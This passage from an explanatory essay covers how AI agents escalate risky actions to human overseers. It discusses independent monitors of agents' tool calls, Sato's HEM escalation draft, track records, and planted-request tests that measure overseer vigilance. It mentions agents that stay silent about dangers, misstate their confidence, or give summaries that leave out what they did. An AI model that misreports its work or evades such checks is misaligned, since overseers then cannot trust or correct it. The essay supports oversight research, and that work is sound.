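The accuracy of a consequence statement depends on the system that writes it. Hossain and colleagues used a separate monitor that records the agent's tool calls and traces where each file came from, without reading the agent's own account. In a test without human reviewers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. An overseer accustomed to clear warnings might be especially likely to approve violations the monitor misses.

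Stating the probability of harm could also help, if the figure is reliable. In the inspector example, suppose the agent marked requests about doubtful actions "20%" and those about bad ones "near certain". An overseer who used to stop everything could now inspect the first kind and stop the second, raising the value from 58 to 80.5. This is slightly above the inspector's 80 because the overseer stops the bad actions without inspecting them. But current models often misjudge their own accuracy, so someone should check whether about a fifth of the actions marked "20%" turn out to be harmful.

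Including a recommendation in a request is riskier than including a fact. In the wildlife experiment described earlier, showing people the AI's guess lowered their accuracy. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* also found that the guess increased agreement with the AI by 11.6 percentage points when people were unsure of their own answer, and by 4.5 points when they were confident. A request that ends with "I recommend approving this" might likewise most influence the overseers who are least able to judge it.

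### A proposed common format

An overseer who works with agents from several companies would benefit if the agents' requests had the same structure. Sato (2026) proposes a common structure in *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems*. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In this design, a controller outside the agent pauses the work, sends a signed request to a named person, and allows no further changes until that person decides or a time limit expires.

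Each request identifies its trigger, such as a policy that requires human approval, the agent's declared uncertainty, or an exhausted budget. The overseer can therefore tell whether the agent has doubts or has merely reached a spending limit. If the agent has submitted a statement of intent, the request also includes its goal, the action it wants to take and its stated confidence. A summary of evidence is required only when the agent has observed signs of serious harm or illegal activity.

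Besides approving or stopping an action, overseers can approve it with constraints, redirect the agent or defer the decision, depending on the trigger. In Tong's warehouse, an option like "approve, but slowly" made even a myopic operator willing to intervene.

Sato doesn't trust agents to report their own uncertainty. An agent's declaration of uncertainty is enough to pause the work, but the controller has to run its own tests for observed harms and resource limits, whatever the agent declares. If one of the controller's triggers fires when the agent has expressed no doubt, the controller records a discrepancy. Repeated discrepancies would be evidence that the agent's silence is unreliable, at least for the dangers the triggers cover.

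The draft's format has no dedicated field for how often similar requests have been justified, and an agent's confidence isn't the same as the probability of harm. The text also needs work, since its introduction lists five kinds of trigger but the main part defines ten. Version 04, dated 10 June 2026, is an individual submission with no IETF stream and no recorded consensus, and it expires on 10 December 2026. The draft reports no trial with human overseers.

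### Preparing the overseer

Publishing the escalation rule is the easiest way to help an overseer who would otherwise guess. A useful description would go beyond "the agent asks when it is uncertain" and specify how often the agent asks about harmful actions, how often it asks about harmless ones, and what it does when it doesn't ask.

A description alone may not be enough. The clinicians in the earlier study had confirmed that a withheld prediction was neutral, but still missed more cases when the AI withheld one. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* suggests that they may have needed more training with the tool, and that clinicians with experience of AI may have understood its weaknesses better.

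A track record can supply some of that experience. If the screen showed that 20 of the agent's last 50 requests concerned harmful actions, an overseer who stops every action because they think all the requests concern harmful ones would have a reason to start inspecting. Someone has to investigate independently whether the actions were harmful, because if the system counted a request as justified whenever the overseer stopped the action, an overseer who always stops would produce a perfect record. The count should also restart after an update that changes when the agent asks.

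*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends using performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing an agent's autonomy in advance. The data need to cover both the agent's requests and the actions it took without asking.

Practice works best when people quickly learn whether they were right, but they rarely get that feedback on rare dangers. Airports address this with *threat image projection*, which adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-ray images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this makes threats less rare for screeners and gives them frequent feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* adds that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain. Airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring, and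 the experiments in the second paper examine whether planted threats also directly improve the detection of real ones.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's study showed that planted commands can measure how reviewers respond to approval prompts, but it didn't test whether planting them improves their reviewing.

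A few planted requests can reveal a large difference between overseers. An overseer who catches 80% of dangers would catch at least three out of five planted ones 94% of the time. One who catches 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, would do so 2% of the time. The test also needs harmless requests that look suspicious, or an overseer who refuses everything would get a perfect score. Afterwards, the system has to tell the overseer which requests were planted, so that she doesn't count them as evidence of how dangerous the agent is.

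Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could reuse to judge performance. People may also learn to pass the tests without becoming more careful. A team that wants honest results could use them only for training and scheduling.

Planted requests test only the overseer. To find out whether the agent fails to ask when it should, the team has to inspect a random sample of the actions it took without asking, or give it tasks where it ought to ask and see whether it does. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a similar test, which is to have the agent summarise a deliberately deleted file and check whether it reports that it can't. They also recommend comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. A new overseer benefits most from these checks because she has no experience of what the agent leaves out.
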